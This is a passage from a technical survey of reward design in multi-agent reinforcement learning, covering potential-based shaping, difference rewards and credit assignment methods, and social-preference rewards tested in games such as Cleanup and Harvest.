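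As in the single-agent case, if the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping shifts the return of every policy agent i could use by the same −Φᵢ(s₀), so its best responses do not change. In a Nash equilibrium every agent plays a best response, so the shaped game has the same equilibria as the original. The cancellation does not depend on what the agents observe, so the training software can compute potentials from the full state of the kitchen even when each cook sees only part of it.

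However, a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can influence which one the agents reach. Suppose two cooks can divide the work in either of two ways, with one handling onions and the other serving, and neither gains by switching jobs alone. The designer gives the first cook a potential that rises near the onions and the second cook one that rises near the dishes. Early in training, each cook tries its suggested job more often, and the other learns to work around it. The pair will probably do better than without shaping if the suggested division suits the layout, but if it gives each cook the longer walk, they may settle into a worse division that neither can improve alone.

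Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this effect in experiments where shaping changed how the agents explored and therefore which joint policy they settled on. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice in Complex, Multi-Agent Systems* tested shaping in KeepAway, a simulated football task in which one team tries to hold on to the ball. Three shaping schemes encouraged behaviour such as keeping a minimum distance from teammates or taking on particular roles. Shaping could reduce the players' learning time. Faster learning alone can justify using a good potential, since agents that learn independently have no guarantee of finding the best equilibrium even without shaping.

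The theorem also means that shaping cannot remove a social dilemma. In the cleaning game, each agent makes one choice and the game ends. With a potential of 5 at the start and 0 at the end, shaping subtracts 5 from agent A's payoff whatever the agents choose, so A's four possible payoffs change from 1, −1, 2 and 0 to −4, −6, −3 and −5. A still gains one point by not cleaning, and the only equilibrium is still the one where nobody cleans. No other potential would change this, because shaping preserves the equilibria.

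In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents can respond to each other's earlier choices, so some equilibria may involve cooperation. Lu and colleagues mention that Babes and colleagues used shaping to help players learn equilibrium policies in such a game. A potential can make cooperative equilibria easier to find where they exist, but it cannot create them. A potential for the whole team also doesn't show which agent deserves credit for a result, so some researchers combine potentials with difference rewards.

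### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, for example because the agents' own experience has produced better estimates of how good each state is. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if each potential is the one in force when the agent was in that state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

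where t is the time at which the agent reached s and t′ the time at which it reached s′. The value that the agent gains on reaching a state is then the same value that it loses on leaving, and the sum cancels as before.

Devlin and Kudenko showed that agents can settle on a policy while the potential is still changing, which some researchers had argued was impossible. They trained single agents and groups with potentials that kept changing at random, and the guarantees still held. Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one is not equivalent to a different starting table, because a table filled in before training cannot reflect later changes. The difference is temporary for a single agent that meets the usual conditions for convergence, but it may permanently change which equilibrium several agents reach.

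Bahrpeyma adds that when a potential depends on something inside the learner, such as its current value estimates or the contents of its memory, the proof applies to a larger decision problem whose state includes those internal quantities. The proof then does not guarantee that the best policies in the original environment stay the same.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Many designers find it easier to say which actions are good than to assign a number to every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that accepts any reward as advice and learns a matching potential from it. The potential depends on both the state and the action, and the algorithm learns it as the negative of the expected discounted sum of the advice. Once the potential converges, the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice. They claimed that the best policy would not change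 if the potential started at zero.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, refuted this claim in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The telescoping sum now leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares them. The original proof used the potential's initial value for this correction, so a potential that started at zero seemed to need none. The correction should use the current value, which moves away from zero as soon as learning begins. The kitchen example shows why the claim could not be true in general. If the advice is 3 points for every dish, the learned shaping reward ends up giving 3 points for every dish, which brings back the loop.

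Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a grid of four squares, where the agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and the advice rewarded moves away from it. The corrected version converged to the best policy, but the original method never did, even with more exploration. When they reversed the advice to point towards the goal, however, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential became more negative during learning, so the correction subtracted more from the recommended actions than the agent had received for taking them.

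Their alternative does not change the reward. The agent learns its ordinary value estimates and a separate estimate of the advice, then adds a weighted version of the advice estimate to the value estimates when it chooses an action. The weight falls steadily to zero before training ends, much as Carroll and colleagues faded out their intermediate rewards. In the small grid, this worked with both good and bad advice. The designer still has to decide how quickly to withdraw the advice, and the agent learns without it for the rest of training.

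Forbes and colleagues designed another method for intrinsic rewards, such as bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states. The agent receives its bonuses as usual, then loses their total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step of the episode. In two small grid environments, this prevented agents from settling on poor policies and could speed up training. However, discounting can make the final deduction large. In a 400-step episode with γ = 0.99, a 3-point bonus on the first step requires a deduction of about 165 points on the last. Forbes and colleagues also give a more general version that can deduct bonuses earlier. Deducting this bonus on the very next step would take only about 3.03 points, but the agent would keep the bonus for only one step.

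### How implementations break the cancellation

The proofs depend on exact cancellation, which ordinary training software can disturb in several ways. The table uses the earlier example of the cook who picks up a dish with a potential of 3 and puts it down on the next step, with γ = 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

| Implementation | Picking up | Putting down, after discounting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
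| Correct | 2.97 | −2.97 | 0 |
| Shaping uses γ = 1, the learner uses 0.95 | 3.00 | −2.85 | 0.15 |
| The potential of a dish falls to 1 in between, and the software uses the new value for putting it down | 2.97 | −0.99 | 1.98 |
| The software divides rewards by 1 at first and by 1.5 a step later | 2.97 | −1.98 | 0.99 |
| The episode ends before the cook puts the dish down, and the final potential is not zero | 2.97 | none | 2.97 |

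The mismatch in discount factors comes from a published system. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents to carry items through a simulated factory. They used γ = 1 for shaping and, in most experiments, γ = 0.95 for learning. They acknowledged that this voids the guarantee but judged the practical effect negligible, based on a further experiment that used the same γ for both. However, they put every requirement of the task into the potential and used no separate task reward, so their result is weak evidence about whether such a mismatch is harmless when there is a task reward to preserve.

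Potentials that change over time cause problems with a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which many algorithms learn repeatedly. If the software keeps the old potential for one end of a stored step and computes a new one for the other end, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this error from recomputing both ends with the current potential. Recomputing both is valid shaping at any given moment, but the reward then changes slightly with each revision, and the theory does not establish how well the learner will cope with those changes.

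Reward normalisation rescales rewards to keep their typical size steady. Dividing all rewards by one fixed number is harmless, because it scales the task reward and the shaping reward alike. But most implementations update the divisor during training, so an agent may gain potential at one scale and lose it at another. Capping large rewards is also risky, because an agent might gain potential in many small steps whose rewards fall below the cap, then lose it in one large step whose penalty the cap reduces.

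The end of an episode needs care because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) has not shrunk to zero, and the agent can influence which state it ends in. In a 400-step kitchen episode, a cook who finishes with a dish in hand keeps only about 0.05 points. In a battle that ends after 20 steps, the same potential would be worth about 2.45 points. As Forbes and colleagues explain, Grześ solved this problem in 2017 by setting the potential to zero in the final state of every episode, so the last step removes whatever shaping reward the agent still holds.

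### Safe shaping can still slow learning

None of these theorems guarantees faster learning, and the dish potential may slow it. A cook can carry only one thing at a time, so a cook with a dish cannot load onions. The potential makes holding a dish attractive even before any soup is cooking, and the cook loses 3 points by putting it down. A cook that has never seen a delivery may take a long time to learn that putting the dish down is worth losing those points, even though the potential doesn't change the best policy. A potential that applies only while a soup needs a dish would avoid this.

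The experimental results are also mixed. Learning was slower with Behboudian and colleagues' corrected method, for example. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. However, learning was significantly less sensitive to the scale of the potential-based terms, which could save a designer much tuning.

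### A potential from a vision-language model

A potential for a long team game is hard to write by hand because it has to evaluate the whole situation. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used a vision-language model, a network trained on images and their captions. They applied it to a football simulator in which eleven learning players faced a scripted opponent. Episodes lasted up to 3,000 steps, and the task reward came only from goals.

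At each step, the software draws the state of the pitch as an image. The model, CLIP, converts this image and a written instruction into two lists of numbers. The potential is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is high when the image matches the instruction. One instruction describes home players who "show cooperative attacking tactics". The potential is zero on the final step, as the theory requires. Every 50 rounds of training, a larger model watches a replay of the latest match and chooses the next instruction from a prepared list.

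Ma and colleagues compared their method with three standard algorithms and with a simpler potential, which valued positions on the pitch using data from the 2018 World Cup. Against an easy opponent, teams trained with their method reached the highest final win rate but learned more slowly than most of the others. Against a hard opponent, they did clearly better than every alternative. Teams trained with the simpler potential and two of the standard algorithms stopped improving after about 15 million steps, with one player dribbling towards goal while the rest ran to the edges of the pitch.

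Ma and colleagues' method did better than the simpler potential, which suggests that a potential's content matters. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the vision-language model, because their method also changed its potential during training and the simpler one did not. When they kept a single instruction throughout training, the teams developed a matching style. For example, an instruction to attack led to more shots, and one about dribbling led to more passes. Potentials cannot add equilibria, so these styles probably reflect different equilibria of the same game, or policies that had not yet reached one when training stopped.

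## Giving each agent credit for a shared result

A potential can make a sparse reward denser, but if every agent receives the same number, none of them can tell from it what its own action contributed. This gets harder as the team grows. Suppose each of 100 agents cleans with probability one half, and each cleaner adds 1 to the team score. An agent's own choice changes the score by 1, while the other 99 agents' choices make it vary with a standard deviation of √(99 × 0.25), or about 5. The agent can find its own effect only by comparing its average score when it cleaned with its average score when it did not. It needs about 400 rounds for the true difference of 1 to be twice the standard error, and about 4,000 rounds on a team of 1,000. The averages also drift over those rounds because the other agents are learning too.

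Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, treated this as the problem of designing private rewards that produce a high team score when each agent pursues its own. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, required these rewards to be factored and learnable. A private reward is factored if, whenever one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, that agent's reward rises exactly when the team score rises. A reward's learnability is how strongly it depends on the agent's own action compared with the other agents' actions. In the cleaning example, the team score is factored, but the agent's effect on it is only about one fifth the size of the noise. A reward for standing still would be very easy to learn from but not factored.

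### Difference rewards

Let G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be the team score when agent i takes action aᵢ and the others take the actions a₋ᵢ. The designer can subtract any term b that depends only on the others' actions:

private rewardᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − b(a₋ᵢ)

If agent i switches to another action aᵢ′, b stays the same, so the agent's reward changes by G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), which is the change in the team score. The reward is therefore factored whatever b is, so the designer can choose b to cancel as much noise as possible.

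The difference reward, which gave the idle cook nothing, sets b to the team's score without agent i. The wonderful life utility, named after the Frank Capra film, replaces the agent's action with a fixed default. The default can be "do nothing", which usually gives the difference reward again, but any action will do. For the aristocrat utility, b is the average score over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how often it chooses them. In the cleaning example, the four rewards are:

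| Reward | If the agent cleans | If it does not | Noise from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 50.5 on average | 49.5 on average | About 5 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | None |
| Wonderful life utility, default "clean" | 0 | −1 | None |
| Aristocrat utility | 0.5 | −0.5 | None |

The noise disappears because each cleaner's contribution is the same whatever the others do. When contributions interact, some noise remains. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, show that under mild approximations the aristocrat utility then has the highest learnability of this family, although its average can be hard to compute.

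For a single joint decision, Garrido-Merchán proves that difference rewards leave the game with the same Nash equilibria in which no agent randomises. They therefore don't solve the three-action game in which two agents settle on a reward of 4 when 10 was available. While an agent's partner chooses at random, the term that difference rewards subtract lowers the average reward for all three actions equally, so the third action still has the highest average.

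Difference rewards also need not add up to the team score. If a delivery worth 20 points needs both cooks, removing either one loses all 20, so each cook's difference reward is 20. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a shared gain, gives each cook 10. It averages an agent's contribution over every possible group of the others, so the shares always add up to the team score, but an exact calculation for *n* agents takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons per agent. The Shapley value can also fail to be factored. For example, agent 1's action might lower the team score by 5 if agent 2 does nothing and raise it by 1 if agent 2 helps. Even when agent 2 helps, agent 1's Shapley share is the average of −5 and 1, which is −2, so agent 1 gets a higher reward by not acting, although acting would raise the team score.

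### The bar problem

Wolpert and colleagues tested the theory on a version of the El Farol bar problem. Every week, each of 168 agents picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors was worth x × e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, and the team score was the total over the week. Seven nights with six visitors each would take only 42 agents, so the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

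All the agents used the same simple learning rule. Only the reward differed:

| Reward | What each agent received | Average team score |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | The total for all seven nights | 6.01 |
| Equal shares | The value of its night divided by the number of visitors | 3.25 |
| Wonderful life | The total minus what it would have been had the agent stayed away | 13.05 |

These scores come from a comparison after 2,000 weeks. Agents that learned from the team score eventually reached the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the wonderful life reward. In an easier version where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as with that reward.

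Equal shares did worst, although they add up exactly to the team score and may look fairest. Each visitor always receives the most on the emptiest night, so the agents spread out until about 24 came every night. At that point, each visitor receives about 0.018 but lowers the night's value by about 0.058. Under the wonderful life reward, an agent on the crowded seventh night receives roughly 0 and would receive −0.03 for joining a night that already has six visitors, so it stays where it is.

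The bar problem suits this method unusually well because an agent can work out its reward from the attendance on its own night. Tumer and Wolpert tried a harder problem, in which up to 1,000 agents each decided whether to include their own faulty measuring device in a set, with the goal of making the errors cancel. After 200 steps, agents using the aristocrat utility did best, outperforming a greedy search by up to a factor of 20. Agents using the team score struggled to learn. With the wonderful life utility, adding devices improved results only about as much as it did with random choice.

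### Working out what would have happened

The practical difficulty is obtaining the subtracted term. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes that designers can calculate it directly in some domains and have to estimate it in others. Even with a good simulator, calculating it for large teams takes a lot of computation. *Look Back* (2026) counts one evaluation for what actually happened and one more per agent for difference rewards, or 61 per episode for a team of 60.

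Credit is also harder to assign when an agent acts long before the reward arrives. Suppose one cook loads the onions and the other serves the soup 30 steps later. If the designer removes the first cook only from the moment of delivery, the soup is still delivered, and the first cook gets no credit. Wolpert and colleagues instead reset everything the agent's actions affected to a fixed value and recalculate the score. The designer needs to know what the agent affected but does not need a model of the environment, because this method does not simulate how the episode would have gone without the agent.

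An agent's earlier actions can also change what the others do later, and so change the score that the designer subtracts. The single-decision proof does not cover this case. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues point out in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2014) that because difference rewards are not potential-based, they must alter the equilibria in some environments.

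### Changing the learner instead

The designer can also leave the team reward alone and change how the agents learn from it. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it was than some baseline. Any baseline b that does not depend on the agent's action leaves the average update unchanged, because the action probabilities always sum to 1:

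Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) × b = b × ∇Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced a method called COMA that uses this freedom to assign credit. Its test was combat in StarCraft, where the researchers could not reset the game to an arbitrary state and replay it with a different action. COMA therefore trains a critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after joint action a in state s. Agent i's advantage is

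Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′) × Q(s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ))

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions and the others' actions stay fixed. This is the aristocrat utility with the critic's estimate in place of the team score. If the critic expects a return of 18 when a cook adds an onion and 14 when it waits, and the cook does each half the time, the baseline is 16 and adding the onion has an advantage of 2. The estimate includes later rewards, so the cook gets credit for a soup that its partner serves much later.

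Oliehoek argues in *AAMAS'21* that the subtraction needs accurate values from the critic, whereas the reward function may already be known, or may be easier to learn than Q because it does not change as the agents improve. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues therefore apply the subtraction to the reward itself in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2021), and train a network to predict the reward where it is unknown. Oliehoek reports potentially large gains, especially with many agents.

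*QMIX* (2018) gives each agent a network that values the agent's actions from what the agent has observed, and a mixing network combines these values into an estimate, Q_tot, for the whole team. Training fits Q_tot to the team reward, and the error passes back through the mixing network to adjust each agent's values. This assigns credit without calculating any counterfactual. The mixing weights depend on the full state but are never negative, so raising one agent's value can never lower Q_tot. After training, each agent picks its highest-valued action, and together these choices maximise Q_tot. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) explains that an earlier method, VDN, just adds the agents' values together.

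A mixing network with non-negative weights cannot represent a game in which one agent's better action depends on the other's choice. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two agents and two actions each, in which the team earns 8 if both choose the first action, 0 if both choose the second, and −12 if they differ. The best sum of separate values for the two agents is off by 8 for every pair of actions, however much data the agents collect. It still ranks the best pair first, so the agents can still choose correctly despite the error. In the three-action game, however, a sum fitted to random play ranks the third action highest for both agents, which leads them to the same poor result of 4.

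A difference reward works with almost any learning algorithm, and the designer can inspect the numbers before training. It is probably the better choice when the designer knows the scoring rule and can easily calculate the score without a given agent, as in the bar example. COMA and QMIX learn from the team reward alone and can credit delayed effects, which suits games such as StarCraft. But they need information about the whole team during training, and the accuracy of their credit depends on the values they learn.

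### Combining credit with potentials

A difference reward measures an agent's contribution but doesn't guide its exploration, which a potential can do. Devlin and colleagues combined the two in a method called DRiP, which adds potential-based shaping to the difference reward. They tested it on a problem in which 100 agents choose among five sections of a beach, each of which is best with seven visitors. With a potential that assigned each agent to a section, and so nearly specified the solution, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. With a misleading potential, DRiP's final performance was still about as good as that of agents trained on the team score with its most helpful potential.

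In a second test, four agents moved around a grid to observe four points of interest, and only the best observation of each point counted. Rewarding each agent for its own observations worked as well as the difference reward on a small grid and better on a 100 × 100 grid. The agents had less reason to get in one another's way than on the beach. The difference reward may also have given an agent little guidance, since it stays at zero while teammates have better views of every point. Adding a potential that drew agents away from the centre raised the difference reward's result by 196%, and this combination did best of all.

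Devlin and colleagues also tried a method they call CaP, which uses the score without agent i as that agent's potential. It keeps the equilibria of the original game and needs no extra domain knowledge. CaP did significantly better than the team score alone, but worse than DRiP. They recommend it only where the designer needs a guarantee that the equilibria won't change.

### Dividing one final reward over agents and time

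If the team receives a single reward at the end of an episode, the designer has to divide it among steps as well as agents. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to do both. Their method, TAR², gives agent i at step t the reward

rᵢ,ₜ = w′ᵢ,ₜ × wₜ × R

where R is the team's return for the episode, wₜ is the share that belongs to step t, and w′ᵢ,ₜ is agent i's part of that share. The network learns to predict the final return from the whole episode, unlike methods such as LIIR, which learn individual rewards from their effect on the team's performance.

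Kapoor and colleagues argue that this is potential-based shaping and so preserves the best policy. However, their potential at the end of an episode equals the agent's total share of the return instead of zero, so the extra rewards do not cancel. In their proof, an agent receives the original return plus its share. It gets 15 when the team return is 10 and its share is 50%, but 16.2 when the return is 9 and its share is 80%. An agent that can influence its share may therefore gain by lowering the team's return.

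In tests on a simulated battle of five marines against six, TAR² did better than giving the whole reward at the end, spreading it evenly over the steps, or learning to divide it over time only. The game's hand-set reward for damage, kills and victory still did better than TAR², though its designers had written it for this kind of battle.

### Agents that act in turn

Many teams of language models work in sequence, with each model reading what the earlier ones wrote. Each agent therefore affects the result both directly and through its effect on later agents. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the aristocrat utility to this case. An agent's credit is the expected team reward after its action minus the expected team reward just before it.

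COSAC first fits a simple model of the team reward to a batch of completed runs, usually as a sum of one term per agent. For each agent, it then samples how the later agents would respond to the action taken and to alternatives, and scores these sampled continuations with the fitted model. This takes extra computation but no extra calls to the real reward, which may be slow or expensive to evaluate.

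COSAC's benefit depended on team size in a simple game where the researchers could calculate the correct credit. They compared it with MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the same team signal, and measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. MA-GRPO had slightly lower regret with two agents (0.116 against 0.125), but COSAC had lower regret with ten (0.102 against 0.125). When the reward depended on whether two agents' choices matched, a sum of separate terms did worse than MA-GRPO, with a regret of 0.144 against 0.104. Adding terms for pairs of actions reduced that regret to 0.084.

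Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of four small language models. When the teams were rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer to ten science questions, COSAC had 17% less regret over training than the best alternative. When the reward counted individual correct answers instead, MA-GRPO finished slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. On ten programming tasks, where a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked in turn, COSAC had 61% less regret than MA-GRPO. But one task accounted for 81% of the gain, and without it the reduction was 24%. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so better credit assignment mostly made learning faster.

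### Ranking contributions

A model can estimate each agent's contribution when nobody can calculate it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, show a multimodal model the camera views of two robots and ask which is contributing more to the team. They ask about every pair in both orders because the order can bias the answer, so four robots require 12 comparisons. They then use a statistical model to convert the wins, losses and ties into a score for each robot, and rescale the scores to add up to 1 to serve as potentials.

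The scores are relative, so they do not show whether the team is doing well. Two robots that contribute equally each get 0.5, whether both are succeeding or stuck. The team reward still has to provide that information, and the potential only guides exploration.

The tests used simulated robots that received sparse rewards and dropped out when their batteries ran down. After training, two robots passed through a doorway without colliding in 52% of attempts, three herded sheep successfully in 68%, and four collected all the balls in 46%. Every competing method stayed below 50% on all three tasks, and QMIX and COMA never learned to cooperate meaningfully. Dividing credit well may not help much when the team rarely earns a reward.

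Asking the model for a score for each robot, instead of a comparison, gave less stable and generally worse results in these tasks. In Overcooked, where the goal is more explicit, scores and comparisons worked about equally well. The best models agreed with a hand-written dense reward on just over 70% of comparisons, and most errors came when all the robots were facing a wall. Wang and colleagues also transferred the doorway policy to two real robots, which succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts.

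## Setting rewards by hand when agents' interests conflict

Because potentials preserve a game's equilibria, they cannot get the two agents in the cleaning game to clean. The designer has to change the equilibria by making each agent's training reward depend on what the others receive. The designer must then choose how much weight to give the others' payoffs and in what form to include them.

### Mixing in the other agent's payoff

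The simplest design is a weighted average:

training rewardᵢ = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × the other agent's payoff

Cleaning lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so it changes the agent's training reward by −(1 − w) + 2w, or 3w − 1. When w exceeds 1/3, this change is positive whatever the other agent does, so both agents clean. When w is 1/2, each agent's training reward is half the team reward.

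Higher weights can leave the pair worse off. With w = 0.8, an agent would increase its weighted reward by giving up 3 points to hand the other 1, although their total would fall by 2. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) point out that an agent with a weight of at most 1/2 lowers its own payoff only when this raises the total.

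OpenAI used the same kind of mixing in OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Each of its five heroes, the characters on a team, learned from a hand-set reward in which some events paid the whole team and others only the hero responsible. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, a setting named team spirit, τ, then blended each hero's own total ρᵢ with the team average ρ̄:

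rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing. At τ = 0, that hero keeps all 10. At τ = 0.5, it receives 6 and the others receive 1 each, and at τ = 1, all five receive 2. The heroes had no real conflict of interest, and OpenAI ultimately wanted them to maximize only the team's success, which corresponds to τ = 1. It introduced τ to help with credit assignment, since at lower values a hero's reward depends more on its own actions.

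Changing τ also changes the balance between the hand-set weights. At τ = 0, a 1-point reward is worth the same to the hero who earns it whether or not its teammates also receive it, but at τ = 1, a reward that only that hero receives is worth a fifth as much to it as one the whole team receives. OpenAI also adjusted the rewards according to game time, because heroes grow much stronger during a match and learning would otherwise have concentrated on the late stages.

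### Penalising unequal payoffs

The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed a different formula in 1999 to explain why people in experiments often refuse to take advantage of one another. For N agents it is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents. The weight α penalises being behind and β penalises being ahead. This is known as inequity aversion. The table compares it with mixing, from agent A's side of the cleaning game.

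| What happens | A's own payoff | Mixed, w = 0.4 | Inequity aversion, α = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A cleans | −1 | 0.2 | −2.5 |
| Only B cleans | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Nobody cleans | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B cleans, A receives 1 for cleaning and 2 − 3β for not cleaning, so any β above 1/3 makes cleaning the best reply. If B does not clean, A receives −1 − 3α for cleaning and 0 for not cleaning, so neither weight can make A clean alone. With β above 1/3, inequity aversion therefore makes joint cleaning stable, but nobody cleaning is also an equilibrium. Mixing with w above 1/3 makes cleaning the best choice whatever the other agent does.

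Whether both agents end up cleaning depends on what each expects the other to do. With α = β = 0.5, A gains by cleaning only if B will clean with probability above 5/6. Setting α to zero lowers this threshold to 2/3, so in this game the penalty for being behind makes cooperation harder.

Game theorists call this kind of game a Stag Hunt. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, two players get 2 each if both hunt the stag, and a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. Suppose a player who hunts alone loses 2. A player rewarded only for its own payoff should hunt if the probability that its partner will hunt is above 3/4. If its reward weighs both payoffs equally, the threshold falls to 3/8. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that increasing the weight either player puts on its partner's payoff widens the range of starting beliefs from which the players learn to hunt together. In their simulations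 of pairs, changing one agent's reward worked almost as well as changing both.

Groups of five were less responsive. Changing only the central agent's reward in a star-shaped network could greatly affect the whole group. In a game where everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort any agent made, even changing many agents' rewards sometimes failed to help.

### Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

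Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, carried the formula over to longer games. They trained groups of five in Cleanup and in Harvest, an orchard where apples regrow faster the more apples remain nearby, and never regrow in an area that agents have stripped bare. Because agents earn their rewards at different times, the comparison uses running totals that fade:

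eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

where λ helps set how quickly old rewards fade. Their strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. The second figure looks tiny beside the 1/3 that the cleaning game requires, but the penalty now applies at every step. If the running total shrank by 5% a step, a single apple would add 20 to it over time, and a β of 0.05 would eventually take back the apple's whole value from an agent whose partners had none.

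In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead led two agents to clean consistently, and the collective return was large. The penalty for being behind did not help. In Harvest, giving all five agents the penalty for being ahead brought only a small improvement, whereas a single agent penalised for being behind could sustain the orchard by firing a beam at agents that took too many apples. Each hit took 1 point from the agent that fired and 50 from the target, and the groups lost a great deal of reward this way.

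Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents learn first. In Cleanup, early training produces several agents that clean, and joint cleaning can develop from there. In Harvest, it produces overharvesting, which fines can discourage as it happens. When they delayed the inequity penalties in a further experiment, the benefit disappeared in both games. Much of the gain thus seems to come from an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up only much later.

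Tests in 2026 have been less favourable to inequity aversion. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found that the collective reward of inequity-averse groups in Harvest rose quickly, peaked, and then fell to a significantly lower level. A reward combining altruism with fairness learned more slowly but ended near that peak, so its advantage was mainly that it did not decline. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of seven agents in a similar orchard, and the inequity-averse groups ended with a total reward of −1,935. These agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

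### Aiming for a ratio of rewards

Social value orientation, a measure from social psychology, describes how a person would like rewards to be divided between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the division as an angle, θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward), and give each agent

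Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − θ|

A target of 0° favours the agent itself, 45° favours an equal division, and 90° favours the other agents. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play. They compared populations that shared one target with populations whose targets varied around an average.

| Targets in the population | Total return in Harvest | Total return in Cleanup |
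|---|---|---|
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |

The equal division had almost no effect in Cleanup, probably because five agents with no apples are already equal. McKee and colleagues read the third row as a sign that diversity helps. However, they did not train a population in which every target was 75°, so the high score in Cleanup may come from the average target rather than the diversity. At 45°, where they tested both uniform and diverse populations, diversity made little difference compared with the variation between runs.

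### Rewarding influence over others

*Social influence* is a reward that uses an agent's own payoffs but not those of other agents. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques and colleagues reward each agent for changing what the others do. The training system compares how likely another agent is to take each action with how likely it would have been had the first agent acted differently, and gives a larger reward for a larger difference. If B cleans with probability 0.9 after A moves towards the river, but would have cleaned with probability 0.5 had A acted differently, A has influenced B.

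An agent receives the same reward for its influence whether or not that influence benefits anyone, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out. A could earn as much by blocking B's way to the river as by leading B there. In the one-decision cleaning game, the agents choose simultaneously and cannot influence each other, so this reward does not change the dilemma. It may help agents coordinate in longer games, but the designer still has to give them another reason to coordinate on something useful.

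### Who ends up cleaning

A reward based on the total payoff does not depend on how the agents divide it. McKee and colleagues found that in populations with a 90° target, a small proportion of agents received most of the reward. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) found that in four-agent Cleanup, a collective objective led one agent to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned.

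Mohamed and colleagues measured this division with five agents. When each agent's reward included the others' recent rewards, the group collected 1,530 apples, the most of any design, but the poorest agent earned nothing throughout training. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. A company that owns all five agents may not care which of them cleans, but they would care if each had a different owner.

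Inequity aversion, the seemingly obvious remedy, compares agents' running totals of reward, which are misleading. An agent that has just eaten an apple appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, although apples will soon grow for the cleaner. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that could see each other's rewards stopped eating altogether. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added an estimate of each agent's future reward to its running total. They also hid the others' rewards, so each agent learned to predict its own reward and used that prediction to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw them do. Every agent then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and the total was only about 12% lower.

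This worked when agents saw the whole map. When each agent saw only a 15 × 15 window, the estimates of future earnings became misleading and cooperation collapsed. The orchard game results also need careful interpretation, because a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward achieved the best balance of output and equality in that game.
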